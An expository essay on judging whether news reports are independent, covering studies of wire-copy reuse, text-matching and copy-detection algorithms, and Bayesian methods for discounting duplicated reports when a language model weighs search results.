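Scholars of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad, built a discipline around this problem. Raja (2026) explains in *Grading the Narrators* that they attached to each report the full chain of people who had passed it on, graded every person in the chain, and downgraded any chain with a gap. They then graded the chain by its weakest member. American courts similarly require every link in second-hand testimony to qualify separately.

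Grading by the weakest link somewhat overrates long chains. If a claim passes through three people who each relay it correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, it arrives intact about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), rather than the 90% that the weakest link would suggest.

Headlines often drop the attribution because space is short. An article may begin "The finance minister has resigned, a senior ministry official said on Tuesday" under the headline "Finance minister resigns". Some headlines go much further. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) describes how the *Daily Mail* turned a dry government press release about guidelines for school nurses into a front-page story headlined "A Birth-control Nurse for All Schools". A model that sees only headlines and snippets in its search results will tend to pick up the strongest version of a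 claim. It should take the claim from the sentence in the article where the reporter explains how they know it.

### What the written standards require

The International Fact-Checking Network accredits organisations that follow its code. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires them to use the best available primary sources where suitable ones exist, and to explain why when they use secondary ones. They must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one source is relevant. They must also disclose any interests of a source that readers might reasonably think affect the accuracy of its evidence.

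The resignation story falls well short of this standard, because none of the eleven pages names the person its information came from. But a checker could satisfy the rule about named sources and still have only one origin. Two cabinet ministers might confirm the resignation on the record after hearing about it from the same press secretary. The rule still makes shared origins less likely, since a reader can ask a named person how they know.

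News organisations have to publish faster than fact-checkers and have looser rules on sources. The AP's published rules permit an anonymous source only if the material is information rather than opinion, is vital to the story and is unavailable on the record, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. Its reporters should normally look for a second source as well. Reuters treats a story that rests on one anonymous source as an exception that needs a supervisor's approval. The BBC's guidelines discourage relying on a single source and prefer a named one.

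If the agency in the resignation story follows rules like these, an editor there has probably asked who the official is and how the official knows. An outsider can't check this, but it gives some reason to trust the story.

### How copies come about

News articles typically carry no citations, as *What's in the News?* (2025) points out, even though much of their content comes from earlier articles, wire reports or press releases. A model has to work out from other evidence how a claim reached an article, and there are several common routes.

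The simplest case is licensed wire text. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how American news agencies distribute stories from their own bureaus and from member newspapers. Agency staff edit the stories, local bureaus may edit them again, and newspapers cut them to fit. If a regional paper breaks a story and an agency distributes it, the two reports look like separate sources, even though the better-known agency's report is a copy of the paper's.

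A newspaper can also rewrite agency text and put a staff writer's name on it. Lewis and colleagues found a front-page *Daily Telegraph* story, with a reporter's byline, about problems at the Wembley stadium site. Most of its key facts and quotations had appeared the day before in copy from the Press Association (PA), Britain's national news agency, and the rest had appeared in two other newspapers. Other sites aggregate, which means they republish or summarise another outlet's article, often with a link.

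Press releases are harder to spot. Several newsrooms can print the same company's announcement without copying one another, but the company is still the only origin. News agencies also distribute releases. Of the British stories that Lewis and colleagues traced entirely to public relations material, 47% closely matched agency copy.

*The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a fuller account of the same research by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, adds that some journalists consult both the agency's story and the press release behind it. Both texts come from the same press office, though comparing them can feel like checking one source against another.

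### How much of the news is copied

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) provides the most detailed measurement of copying in online news. It covers everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents, and compares each article with all the earlier ones about the same event. Only 32.6% of the text was original. The median article was 14% original, although more than a fifth of articles contained no copied text.

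Most of the copied text came from news agencies, whose customers pay for the right to use it. With agency material left out, the average article took about 16% of its text from other outlets. Only 3.4% of articles named the competitor they had copied.

Outlets also copied quickly. In a quarter of cases, a second outlet had the story within about four minutes. Of the stories an agency broke, 5% appeared elsewhere within a second, because some outlets publish agency text automatically, before anyone there could have checked it.

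The French figures could be too high or too low. The software caught only word-for-word copying, so it missed rewrites. But when several outlets printed the same press release, it treated the first to publish as the author and the others as copiers. The figures also cover only the third of articles that belonged to a widely reported event. Much of the rest was local news, which other outlets had less reason to copy.

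Lewis and colleagues compared 2,207 domestic news stories, published by five British national newspapers in two weeks of 2006, by hand with agency copy and other media. Thirty per cent of the stories repeated such material almost word for word and another 19% depended mainly on it, yet only 1% carried an agency credit. Some of the overlap may have arisen because reporters used the same sources as the agency, but the researchers considered this unlikely, since most journalists look at the agency's version first.

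*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found similar habits in 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, of which 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. That is a minimum, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many of the matching articles would have been outside it. The software linked most of the copied articles in pairs or small groups, but 165 groups spanned more than ten outlets.

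A news agency can itself copy heavily from other agencies. Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (*Rewrite the News*, 2026) studied the English service of the Slovenian Press Agency, which has few correspondents abroad and relies on exchange agreements with foreign agencies. They report that 52% of the service's articles reused foreign material, mostly in paraphrase. That figure seems to include articles whose only matches arrived too late to have been the source. By the paper's own counts, 387 of 1,037 articles (37%) had a match that arrived in time.

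All these studies measure shared text, but a model needs a count of each story's origins. The closest figure comes from Lewis and colleagues, who found that 87% of the stories they examined relied on a single primary source. The newspaper made a visible attempt to verify the information or put it in context in only half of those cases, and a meaningful one in fewer than one in five. The data are twenty years old and from one country, but they suggest that a model should treat a typical news story as having one origin until it finds a second.

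### How software finds copies

Software has four main clues to copying: credit lines, links, timestamps and shared wording.

A credit line such as "Reuters" at the top or foot of an article is the easiest sign of copying to spot, but an article without one may still be copied. In the French data, the share of articles that credited the outlets or agencies they copied rose with the amount of copied text, but only from 4% to 32%. Links help trace stories on aggregators, although a link may lead to background reading instead of the source.

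Timestamps can rule out a direction of copying, because an article can't be copied before it exists. Kuntur and colleagues began with 8,432 pairs of similar sentences from Slovenian and foreign articles. They discarded pairs where the Slovenian article came first, leaving 4,004, then kept only the earliest foreign match for each sentence, leaving 1,087. The earliest match is a sensible guess at the source, but the Slovenian writer may have used a later version. Dates on the open web are less trustworthy, because outlets update old articles and may show only the new time.

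To measure shared wording, software usually cuts each article into overlapping sequences of words. With five-word sequences, "The finance minister resigned on Tuesday morning" gives three:

- the finance minister resigned on
- finance minister resigned on Tuesday
- minister resigned on Tuesday morning

Two articles about the same event will share many single words, but they seldom share many five-word sequences by chance. The usual measure of this overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences found in both articles divided by the number of different sequences found in either. If one article has 80 different sequences, another has 90, and they share 70, then together they contain 80 + 90 − 70 = 100 different sequences, and the score is 70/100 = 0.7. Identical articles score 1, and articles with no sequence in common score 0.

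Metales and colleagues treated pairs scoring about 0.6 or more as copies. Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons, so they used MinHash, a standard shortcut that reduces each article to a short list of numbers and estimates the score from those lists.

They then tested the method on 200 reprints edited the way newspapers edit wire copy, with the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% removed. It caught 92% of them. Metales and colleagues calculate that with ten such copies, there is a 57% chance that the method misses at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰, if the misses are unrelated), and a missed copy looks like a second source.

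Jaccard similarity also understates copying in shortened articles. If a newspaper prints only the first 300 words of a 1,000-word wire report, its whole article is copied, but the score is only about 0.3 because most of the report's sequences are missing from the article. Metales and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only the first 2,000 characters of each article. Cagé and colleagues avoided it by measuring what share of each article's text had appeared earlier, which would be 100% in this example. Their measure seems better for deciding whether a particular page adds anything.

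### Where text matching fails

Rewriting quickly defeats the method. An 84-word news brief contains 80 five-word sequences. Changing every fifth word, 16 words in total, alters all of them and reduces the score to zero. Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The text matcher detected none of the 600 rewrites.

They had more success comparing facts. Their test measures what share of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article is absent from the earlier one. A rewrite adds few new ones, while a reporter who has made separate enquiries usually finds another witness or figure. The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% of the rewrites in which a model had invented details to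 make the copy look like original reporting.

However, the test did poorly at detecting copying by people. It flagged only 11 of the 63 pairs of articles that two of the researchers had judged to come from the same source. Journalists who rework a wire story or press release usually add names and figures of their own, often as background, so the result looks like fresh reporting. The test also ignores what an article says about the names in it, so it can't distinguish "the minister confirmed the resignation" from "the minister denied the resignation".

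Another approach converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can match paraphrases, even across languages. Kuntur and colleagues used this for seven languages. But when they tested it on passages with similar wording or subjects, the average similarity was above 0.7 both for true paraphrases and for passages with different meanings. Some of their Slovenian matches may therefore be separate accounts of the same event.

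Software can also wrongly identify articles as copies. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) notes that articles on the same topic often share enough word sequences to appear similar even when neither is syndicated. Of 150 matches that Metales and colleagues examined, 27 were false, all because of shared boilerplate such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing any line that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated most of these errors but also removed seven genuine matches.

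Quotations can lead the software to mistake independent reports for copies. Suppose two reporters attend the same press conference and each writes a short article consisting mostly of the minister's statement. The articles will share long passages, although neither reporter has seen the other's work. If the software groups them as copies, it discards independent evidence of what the minister said.

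Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, call it a false merge when software groups reports with different origins together, and a false split when it separates reports with the same origin. They also prove that no method can always recover the origins from the text alone if the same text could have arisen in more than one way. For example, two articles quoting the same official could have the same wording whether both reporters telephoned the official or one copied the other. A timestamp, a mistake that both articles share, or an answer from one of the reporters can sometimes show which happened.

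### Independence depends on the claim

The two reporters at the press conference each heard what the minister said, so their articles should be counted separately as evidence of the minister's words. But both reporters are relying on the minister for whether the statement was true, so their articles should be grouped as one source on that question.

The same problem arises when an article mixes its own evidence with borrowed evidence, like the newspaper that had the resignation letter but copied the minister's career from the agency. Suppose two newspapers cover the aftermath of the resignation:

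| Claim | Origin in the first paper | Origin in the second paper | Number of origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister resigned | Ministry official, through the agency | The same official, through the agency | 1 |
| The deputy is now running the ministry | Notice in the official gazette | Reporter who saw the deputy chair a budget meeting | 2 |
| The currency fell by 2% | Central bank's published rate | The same published rate | 1 |

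A program that compares whole articles produces a single result for the pair. Treating them as copies because they share three paragraphs about the resignation would discard good evidence about the deputy, but treating them as independent because the rest of the text differs would count the ministry official twice.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by defining origins separately for each claim and splitting any document that draws on several origins into parts before grouping. A model can do roughly the same by listing the claims its answer will make, then identifying which sentence on each page supports each claim and where that sentence's information came from. This takes more work than sorting pages once, so it makes sense only for the claims the user asked about. A second origin also matters more for some claims than for others. It is badly needed for an anonymous official's account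 of a resignation. A second newspaper's report of the exchange rate would add little, because the central bank publishes the rate itself.

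## How much weight copied reports should carry

After a model has worked out which reports share an origin, it still has to decide how strongly to believe what they say. Suppose five outlets say that the finance minister has resigned. Each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no claims of this kind, and before reading them the model put the odds of a resignation at 1 to 1.

An outlet like this reports a resignation with probability 0.8 if the minister has resigned and 0.2 if not, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, the model multiplies the odds by each report's likelihood ratio. If the five outlets have five different origins and their errors are unrelated, the odds rise to 4, 16, 64, 256 and then 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

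Now suppose four of the outlets print whatever the first one prints. Once the model has read the first report, the other four would look the same whether or not the minister had resigned, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds of a resignation stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who mistakes the copies for separate reports, as people often do, puts the risk of error at about one in 1,000 when it is one in five.

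The 80% figure is only for convenience. Real newspapers falsely report a resignation on far fewer than one in five of the days when nobody resigns, so their likelihood ratio would be much higher than 4, while a pure copy would still have a ratio of 1.

Most reprints are harder to classify. A newspaper may copy most but not all of its foreign news, and the model often can't tell whether a particular story was copied. Such a story should count for less than one full report but more than nothing, and there are several ways to calculate how much.

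### Scoring sources by accuracy

Database researchers ran into this problem when merging facts from websites that contradicted one another. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual approach. The software has no answer key, so it simultaneously estimates which sources are reliable and which facts are true. A source gains weight when other reliable sources support its answers.

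One such method also allows for copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate it with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists:

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
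| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 both copy Source 3, Source 4 exactly and Source 5 with an error on Stonebraker. A majority vote among all five sources gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because Source 3's answers are in effect counted three times. A vote among the first three gets everyone right except Carey, who ends in a three-way tie.

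Breaking the tie requires an estimate of each source's accuracy. Call a source's accuracy A, and suppose each question has n possible wrong answers, all equally likely. The source gives the true answer with probability A and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives nA/(1 − A), the likelihood ratio for an answer from that source. Dong and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio, log(nA/(1 − A)), the source's accuracy score. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the method can add up the scores of all the sources that give an answer to get the answer's confidence.

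A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so n is 1 and an outlet that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4. With base-2 logarithms, its score is 2. Five such outlets together score 10, and 2¹⁰ is the 1,024 from before.

For Carey, suppose the first three sources have accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, and there are five possible wrong answers. The likelihood ratios are about 161.7, 7.5 and 3.3, and the base-2 scores are about 7.3, 2.9 and 1.7. Each of the three possible answers that no source gave gets a ratio of 1. The probability of UC Irvine is therefore 161.7/(161.7 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3), or about 0.92. Dong and colleagues print scores of 4.7, 2 and 1.5 for this example, then use 8, 5 and 4 to get 0.9. Those figures don't follow from the formula or from one another, but UC Irvine still comes out as the most probable answer.

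Source 3 is wrong more often than right, but its answer still counts in favour of BEA. Its score is positive because it gives the true answer 40% of the time and any particular wrong answer only 12% of the time.

### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares detecting copying to marking a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who give the same right answers may both have studied, but if they give the same wrong answers they have probably copied, because there are many ways to be wrong.

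The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take two sources that are each right 80% of the time, with ten possible wrong answers per question, and suppose that a copier copies 80% of its answers and finds the rest itself. The equations of Dong and colleagues then give:

| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
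| The same true answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | ÷ 5 |

Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, which multiplies the odds that one copied the other by more than 90,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two questions, which divides the odds by about 14.

Because a shared mistake doesn't show which source copied the other, the method compares each source's accuracy on the answers they share with its accuracy elsewhere. If a tabloid's foreign news matches an agency's and is nearly always right, while the rest of the tabloid is full of errors, the tabloid is more likely to have copied the agency than the reverse.

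### Discounting the copies

The method then goes through the sources that give the same answer one at a time, taking likely originals before likely copiers. For each source S, it calculates I(S), the probability that S gave the answer without copying any source already counted. Suppose a copier copies a fraction c of its answers, and P is the probability that S and an earlier source have a copying relationship. Then S answered independently of that source with probability 1 − cP, and I(S) is the product of these probabilities over all the earlier sources. An answer's confidence is now the sum of each source's accuracy score multiplied by its I(S).

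If c is 0.8 and copying is certain, the three sources that place Halevy at Washington have weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.04. Together they count as 1.24 votes, fewer than two independent votes for Google.

There is a circle here. To find copying, the software needs to know which answers are false. To find the false answers, it needs to discount copies and know which sources are accurate, and a source's accuracy depends on which of its answers are true. Dong and colleagues deal with this by repetition:

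1. Give every source the same accuracy.
2. Estimate the probability of copying between each pair of sources.
3. Calculate the confidence of each answer, discounting likely copies.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its answers are true.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the accuracies settle or the answers start to cycle.

The check for copying has to start in the first round. Without it, Source 3's answers would win the first vote, Sources 3 and 4 would look like the most accurate of the five, and the mistakes they share would be accepted as true.

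*Integrating Conflicting Data*, an earlier paper on the method by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, follows the example round by round. At first the software calculates a 0.87 probability of copying between Sources 1 and 2, because they agree on three of five researchers and it hasn't yet identified the shared answers as true. One round later the probability falls to 0.18, while copying among Sources 3, 4 and 5 still appears almost certain. A version that assumes all sources are equally accurate gets four researchers right but wrongly places Carey at BEA, because the three votes for BEA outweigh a single vote even after being heavily discounted.

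The full version starts every source with an estimated accuracy of 0.8. After one round, the estimate is 0.52 for Source 1 and 0.53 for Source 3. By the fourth round, the estimates are 0.79 and 0.48, and the software's answer for Carey changes to UC Irvine. After the eleventh, they are 0.97 and 0.40, against true values of 1 and 0.4. Because the two sources differed by only 0.01 after the first round, a slightly different table could presumably have led the software to favor Source 3 instead.

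### A test on bookshops

Dong and colleagues tested the method on AbeBooks.com, a site that lists books from many online shops. Their data covered 877 shops, 1,263 computer science books and 24,364 listings, and the task was to find each book's authors. The average book had 19 listings with four different versions of the author list. For 100 books chosen at random, the researchers took the correct authors from the cover.

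Simple voting got the authors right for 71% of those books. Weighting shops by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, discounting copies alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Also giving credit for similar author lists raised it to 89%. The gap between 79% and 83% is only four books, too few to show whether copying matters more than accuracy. The evidence that using both beats voting is much stronger. Across all the books, the full method and voting disagreed on 143, and when the researchers looked up the answers, the full method was right on 119 and voting on 15.

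Shops seem to have copied from the largest catalogues rather than the most accurate ones. Ten shops each appeared to have more than ten copiers, and their average estimated accuracy was only 0.75. One of them, Caiman, listed 1,024 books and had an accuracy of 0.55.

The method assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which is doubtful for books. The most common error in the author lists that voting chose was a missing author, and two shops can easily leave out the same third author without copying each other. The earlier paper includes an extension for cases where some wrong answers are more likely than others. The results changed little when the researchers varied the assumed share of copied answers from 0.5 to 0.95, so the method doesn't depend on getting that number right.

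### Why news is harder than books

The software can compare hundreds of answers from a bookshop but only one from the resignation story, so a developer would need a long record of each outlet's claims to apply the method to news. Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of copying when the claims are yes-or-no. A shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40 when there are ten possible wrong answers, but only by about four when there is one.

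More seriously, Li and colleagues point out that the method stops working when the copiers have picked a good source. Newspapers that reprint a wire service are an example. If the wire service and the newspaper are both right 99% of the time, a hundred shared true stories would little more than double the odds that the newspaper is copying.

On the other hand, at that level of accuracy a single shared mistake (out of ten possible ones) multiplies the odds of copying by 800. An agency's rare bad mistakes are therefore a good opportunity to find out who depends on it. Berti-Equille and colleagues recall that in August 2008 a publisher sent thousands of corporate clients an obituary of Steve Jobs, who was alive, and then retracted it. An outlet that repeated the news of his death could hardly have got it from its own reporter.

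For a current story, checking credit lines and matching text will usually identify reprints sooner than statistics will. The record of shared mistakes is more useful for finding connections that don't show in the wording, such as two outlets relying on the same unnamed official.

Giving every source the same starting accuracy is also risky. Li and colleagues note that the result then depends on the majority of sources, which is fine if most of them are good. If most are poor, it helps to start from a set of known answers or a trusted outside source. A news model could start from outlet ratings, though only as rough guesses.

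### Five reports, recounted

Suppose copying is certain among the five outlets that report the resignation, and each copier copies 80% of its content. The discount gives the reports weights of 1, 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016, so the five count as about 1.25 reports. The odds are 4 to the power of 1.25, or about 5.7 to 1, and the probability is 85%.

That calculation treats each outlet as a possible copier of every outlet before it. Newspapers that take a wire story usually copy the agency, not one another. In the earlier paper, a report's weight depends on how many sources it copies, so four newspapers that copy only the agency get 0.2 each. The five reports then count as 1.8, and the probability is 92%.

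Even this is a shortcut, and the exact answer for a yes-or-no claim isn't hard to calculate. Suppose the agency has reported the resignation, and a newspaper copies it with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes its own enquiries, which are right 80% of the time. If the minister has resigned, the paper agrees with the agency with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If not, it agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.84, or 1.14, so the paper is worth about a tenth of an independent report, rather than the fifth that the shortcut gives. With the agency's report and four such papers, the probability that the minister has resigned is 87%.

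The estimates range from 85% to 92%, depending on who copies whom and how careful the calculation is, but all are far below 99.9%. Whether the model discounts the copies at all matters much more than which of these formulas it uses.

The 80% is an average over everything an outlet publishes, so it applies only when the model has no information about the particular story. If the page credits an agency and adds nothing to the agency's report, the model should treat the claim as copied and give the page no weight.

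### When errors are partly shared

Another discount is based on how much of their error the reports share. If five outlets estimate the size of a crowd outside the ministry from the same police count, part of each outlet's error comes from the police and is common to all five. The rest is the outlet's own, from rounding or from using an earlier version of the count. If ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source, m reports are worth m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones.

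The five reports count as five if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.8, they count as 5/(1 + 0.8 × 4), or about 1.19. Adding more outlets can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. More reports average out the outlets' own errors but do not reduce the error in the police count.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula, which survey statisticians have long used, is exact when errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), have the same variance, and are equally correlated for every pair of reports. These conditions may roughly hold for crowd estimates, but not for reports on whether a minister has resigned. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes using the same discount for any kind of claim, within groups of sources that share an origin. Wu acknowledges that the discount is then exact only when ρ is 0 or 1. Wu also suggests estimating ρ from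 cases with known answers, but hasn't done so or tested the rule for forming groups.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact weights for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. They assumed that an origin is sometimes wrong and that each report sometimes garbles it. When the correlation ρ between reports from one origin is 0.3, three agreeing reports count as 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88. When ρ is 0.6, they count as 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36. The formula therefore gives these reports slightly too much weight, but it is close enough for most purposes because ρ is known only roughly.

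Shao and colleagues also compared some simpler rules for combining six reports, three from each of two origins. The table gives the average squared gap between each rule's probability and the exact one, so lower is better:

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only the earliest report from each origin | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
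| Count the majority view from each origin once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

Counting each origin once discards some evidence unless the reports are perfect copies. At a correlation of 0.3, keeping only the earliest report from each origin does worse than counting every report. At every correlation tested from 0.3 upwards, taking the majority view among the reports from each origin does better than counting every report. This looks like the best simple default for a model that can tell which reports share an origin but doesn't know the correlation.

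### Do followers add anything?

Philosophers have debated whether a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree should count how many others side with each. Alvin Goldman argued that these numbers can be worthless. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a hundred of them is no better than hearing from the guru alone.

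Goldman's argument uses the same likelihood ratios as the example of the five outlets. A follower who is certain to agree with the guru, whether the guru is right or wrong, has a ratio of 1. A follower who agrees 40% of the time when the guru is right, and also 40% of the time when the guru is wrong, has the same ratio and adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement has some value when the follower is more likely to agree if the guru is right than if the guru is wrong.

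A website that automatically publishes an agency's feed is a blind follower in this sense. An editor who runs 40% of the agency's stories, chosen to fit the space on the page, is a non-discriminating reflector, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the stories are true.

The same reasoning applies to a source that always contradicts another. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a film reviewer who always gives the opposite of another reviewer's rating. Similarly, a site that denies everything the government announces would add no evidence by denying the resignation.

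David Coady replied that followers usually choose whom to follow. If many sensible people have chosen the same expert, their choice is some evidence that the expert is good. Coady defends rumours on similar grounds. People don't pass on everything they hear, so a rumour that has been retold many times has got past many listeners who could have dismissed it.

Jennifer Lackey also rejects the idea that dependent agreement counts for nothing. A person can rely on someone's word and still use judgement, by assessing whether the source is reliable, watching for signs that a particular claim is wrong, and taking responsibility for the belief. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. On this view, when people rely on the same source in this way, their agreement can carry weight that the agreement of the guru's followers lacks.

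None of this contradicts Goldman's arithmetic. The disagreement is mostly about how often real followers are as undiscriminating as the guru's, and for newspapers that is an empirical question. By Coady's reasoning, the fact that eight newspapers subscribe to a wire agency is evidence of the agency's general quality. But a model that already has a good estimate of the agency's accuracy has taken that quality into account, and shouldn't count it again for each story. Watching for errors, which is Lackey's point, concerns the individual story, so it can add new evidence.

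Suppose an editor knows the ministry well enough to spot some false stories, and so runs 90% of the agency's true stories about ministers but only 60% of its false ones. The decision to run a story then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the odds of a resignation were 4 to 1 (80%) after the agency's report, the reprint raises them to 6 to 1 (86%). Even without new reporting, a reprint adds some evidence if the editor could have rejected the story and is better than chance at spotting false ones.

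Multiplying by 1.5 for each of eight newspapers would be a mistake, because editors tend to find the same things plausible and so their decisions are correlated. And if editors' choices are informative, so are the choices of those who left the story out. An example from Wu shows how much such omissions can matter. A claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and each source asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If two of three sources assert it, the probability that it is true is 39%, but if only two of six do, the probability is about 0.1%.

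A web search returns the papers that ran a story, not those that considered and rejected it. Wu warns against treating a page missing from the results as a source that declined to make the claim, since the paper may never have considered it. But a model that counts each editor's decision to publish as support, without knowing how many editors declined, will overrate stories that thousands of editors have seen.

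### When a reprint deserves more than zero weight

A reprint should get some weight in any of these cases:

- The newspaper checked something about the claim, even if it went back to the same origin.
- Its editor is more likely to run true agency stories than false ones.
- The model is unsure whether the newspaper copied the claim at all.
- The question is what the agency or the official said, and not whether it was true.

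Additional reports from the same origin help only up to a limit. Suppose the ministry official is right 90% of the time, and each reporter who calls the official conveys the answer correctly 87.5% of the time, which makes a single report right 80% of the time. If two reports agree, they have an 88% chance of being right, and if five agree, 90%. Further calls can't raise the chance above 90%, because they guard against the reporters' mistakes but not the official's. Bara proves more generally that reports can't jointly contain more information about a claim than their common origin does.

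No formula can remove the error that comes from not knowing whether one report copied another. If two outlets that are each right 80% of the time agree, the probability that they are right is 80% if one copied the other and 94% if they are independent. The text can't always show which happened, so it follows from Bara's analysis that any single probability a model gives from the reports alone will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of the two cases. Asking where an outlet got its story often helps more than refining the discount for copying.

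If a model only needs to establish what was said, it can compare eight newspapers that carry the same quotation, credited to a news agency, and easily spot a forged or altered page.

A rough calculation shows how much weight the eight newspapers in the resignation story should carry. Suppose each newspaper has a one in five chance of checking a story, a check stops half of all false stories, and every true story runs. These assumptions are generous given what Lewis and colleagues found. Under them, a false story runs 90% as often as a true one, so each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.11. Eight reprints multiply the odds that the story is true by 2.3, which is less than one independent report from an outlet that is right 80% of the time would. Even 2.3 is too high if the papers that checked all called the same official. The one newspaper that obtained the resignation letter would add more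 than the other seven combined.

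## When a tabloid and a wire service disagree

The tabloids in the resignation story flatly contradict the news agency. Other disagreements between tabloids and wire services only look like contradictions when they turn up in a list of search results. Four situations are easy to confuse:

- **Contradiction.** The agency reports that the minister has resigned, and a tabloid reports that the minister has not.
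- **Exclusive.** A tabloid reports that the minister is having an affair, and no wire service has published anything about it.
- **Different wording.** The tabloid's headline is "Finance boss quits in fury" and the agency's is "Finance minister steps down".
- **Correction.** The tabloid still carries what the agency reported at noon, although the agency withdrew it at three o'clock.

A model that always sides with the wire service handles only the contradiction well. It would treat the agency's silence about the affair as a denial, and it would report a dispute between the two headlines where none exists. Its answer on the withdrawn report would depend on which version of the agency's story it happened to retrieve.

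*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list for web searches in general. Experts labelled 458 queries by the reason their search results differed, and the paper sets out how a model should answer in each case. If a source is wrong, the model should disregard it. If the answer has changed over time, the model should give the latest one. If the results are compatible, the model should combine them without presenting them as a debate.

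In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that telling a model which type of conflict it faces raises the share of suitable answers by about 24 percentage points. But the best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified the type correctly only 70% of the time.

The list has no category for exclusives. Cattan and colleagues compare only pages that answer the question, so an affair that only one tabloid reported would count as "no conflict". The recommended response is then a direct answer with no expression of doubt, which is a bad way to handle an unconfirmed tabloid story.

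### Weighing a contradiction

Suppose that on yes-or-no claims like this one, a wire service is right 97% of the time and a tabloid 70% of the time. (These figures are illustrative, not measurements.) Suppose also that the model began by thinking a resignation as likely as not. The wire's likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.03, or about 32, and each tabloid's is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The wire's report puts the odds of a resignation at 32 to 1, and each independent denial divides them by 2.3:

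| Tabloids that deny the resignation | Odds of a resignation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three, all copying one story | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| Three, independent | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| Four, independent | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| Five, independent | 1 to 2.1 | 32% |
| Six, independent | 1 to 5 | 17% |

The two tabloids in the resignation story seem to have spoken to the same friend, so they count as one denial, and the odds that the minister has resigned stay at 14 to 1. The model can reasonably answer that the minister has probably resigned. It should still mention the denial, because at those odds it will be right about one time in 15.

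### Strict ranking or weighted evidence

If six independent tabloids contradict the wire service, the model's answer depends on its policy. Under a strict ranking, no number of low-rated sources can outweigh a high-rated one, so the model reports the resignation. Under weighted evidence, it adds up the evidence from each source and concludes that the minister has probably not resigned. People who write the rules for prediction markets that settle bets by credible reporting face the same choice.

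When all six tabloids contradict the wire, the weighted answer is five times as likely to be right as the wire's. But if the tabloids' errors really are unrelated, this happens on only about one claim in 240, so perfect weighting gets 97.3% of claims right in this example, compared with 97% for strict ranking.

Mistaking copies for independent reports reduces accuracy far more. If all six tabloids reprint one story and the model counts them separately, it will side with them whenever they contradict the wire, which happens on 31% of claims, and its accuracy will fall to the tabloids' own 70%.

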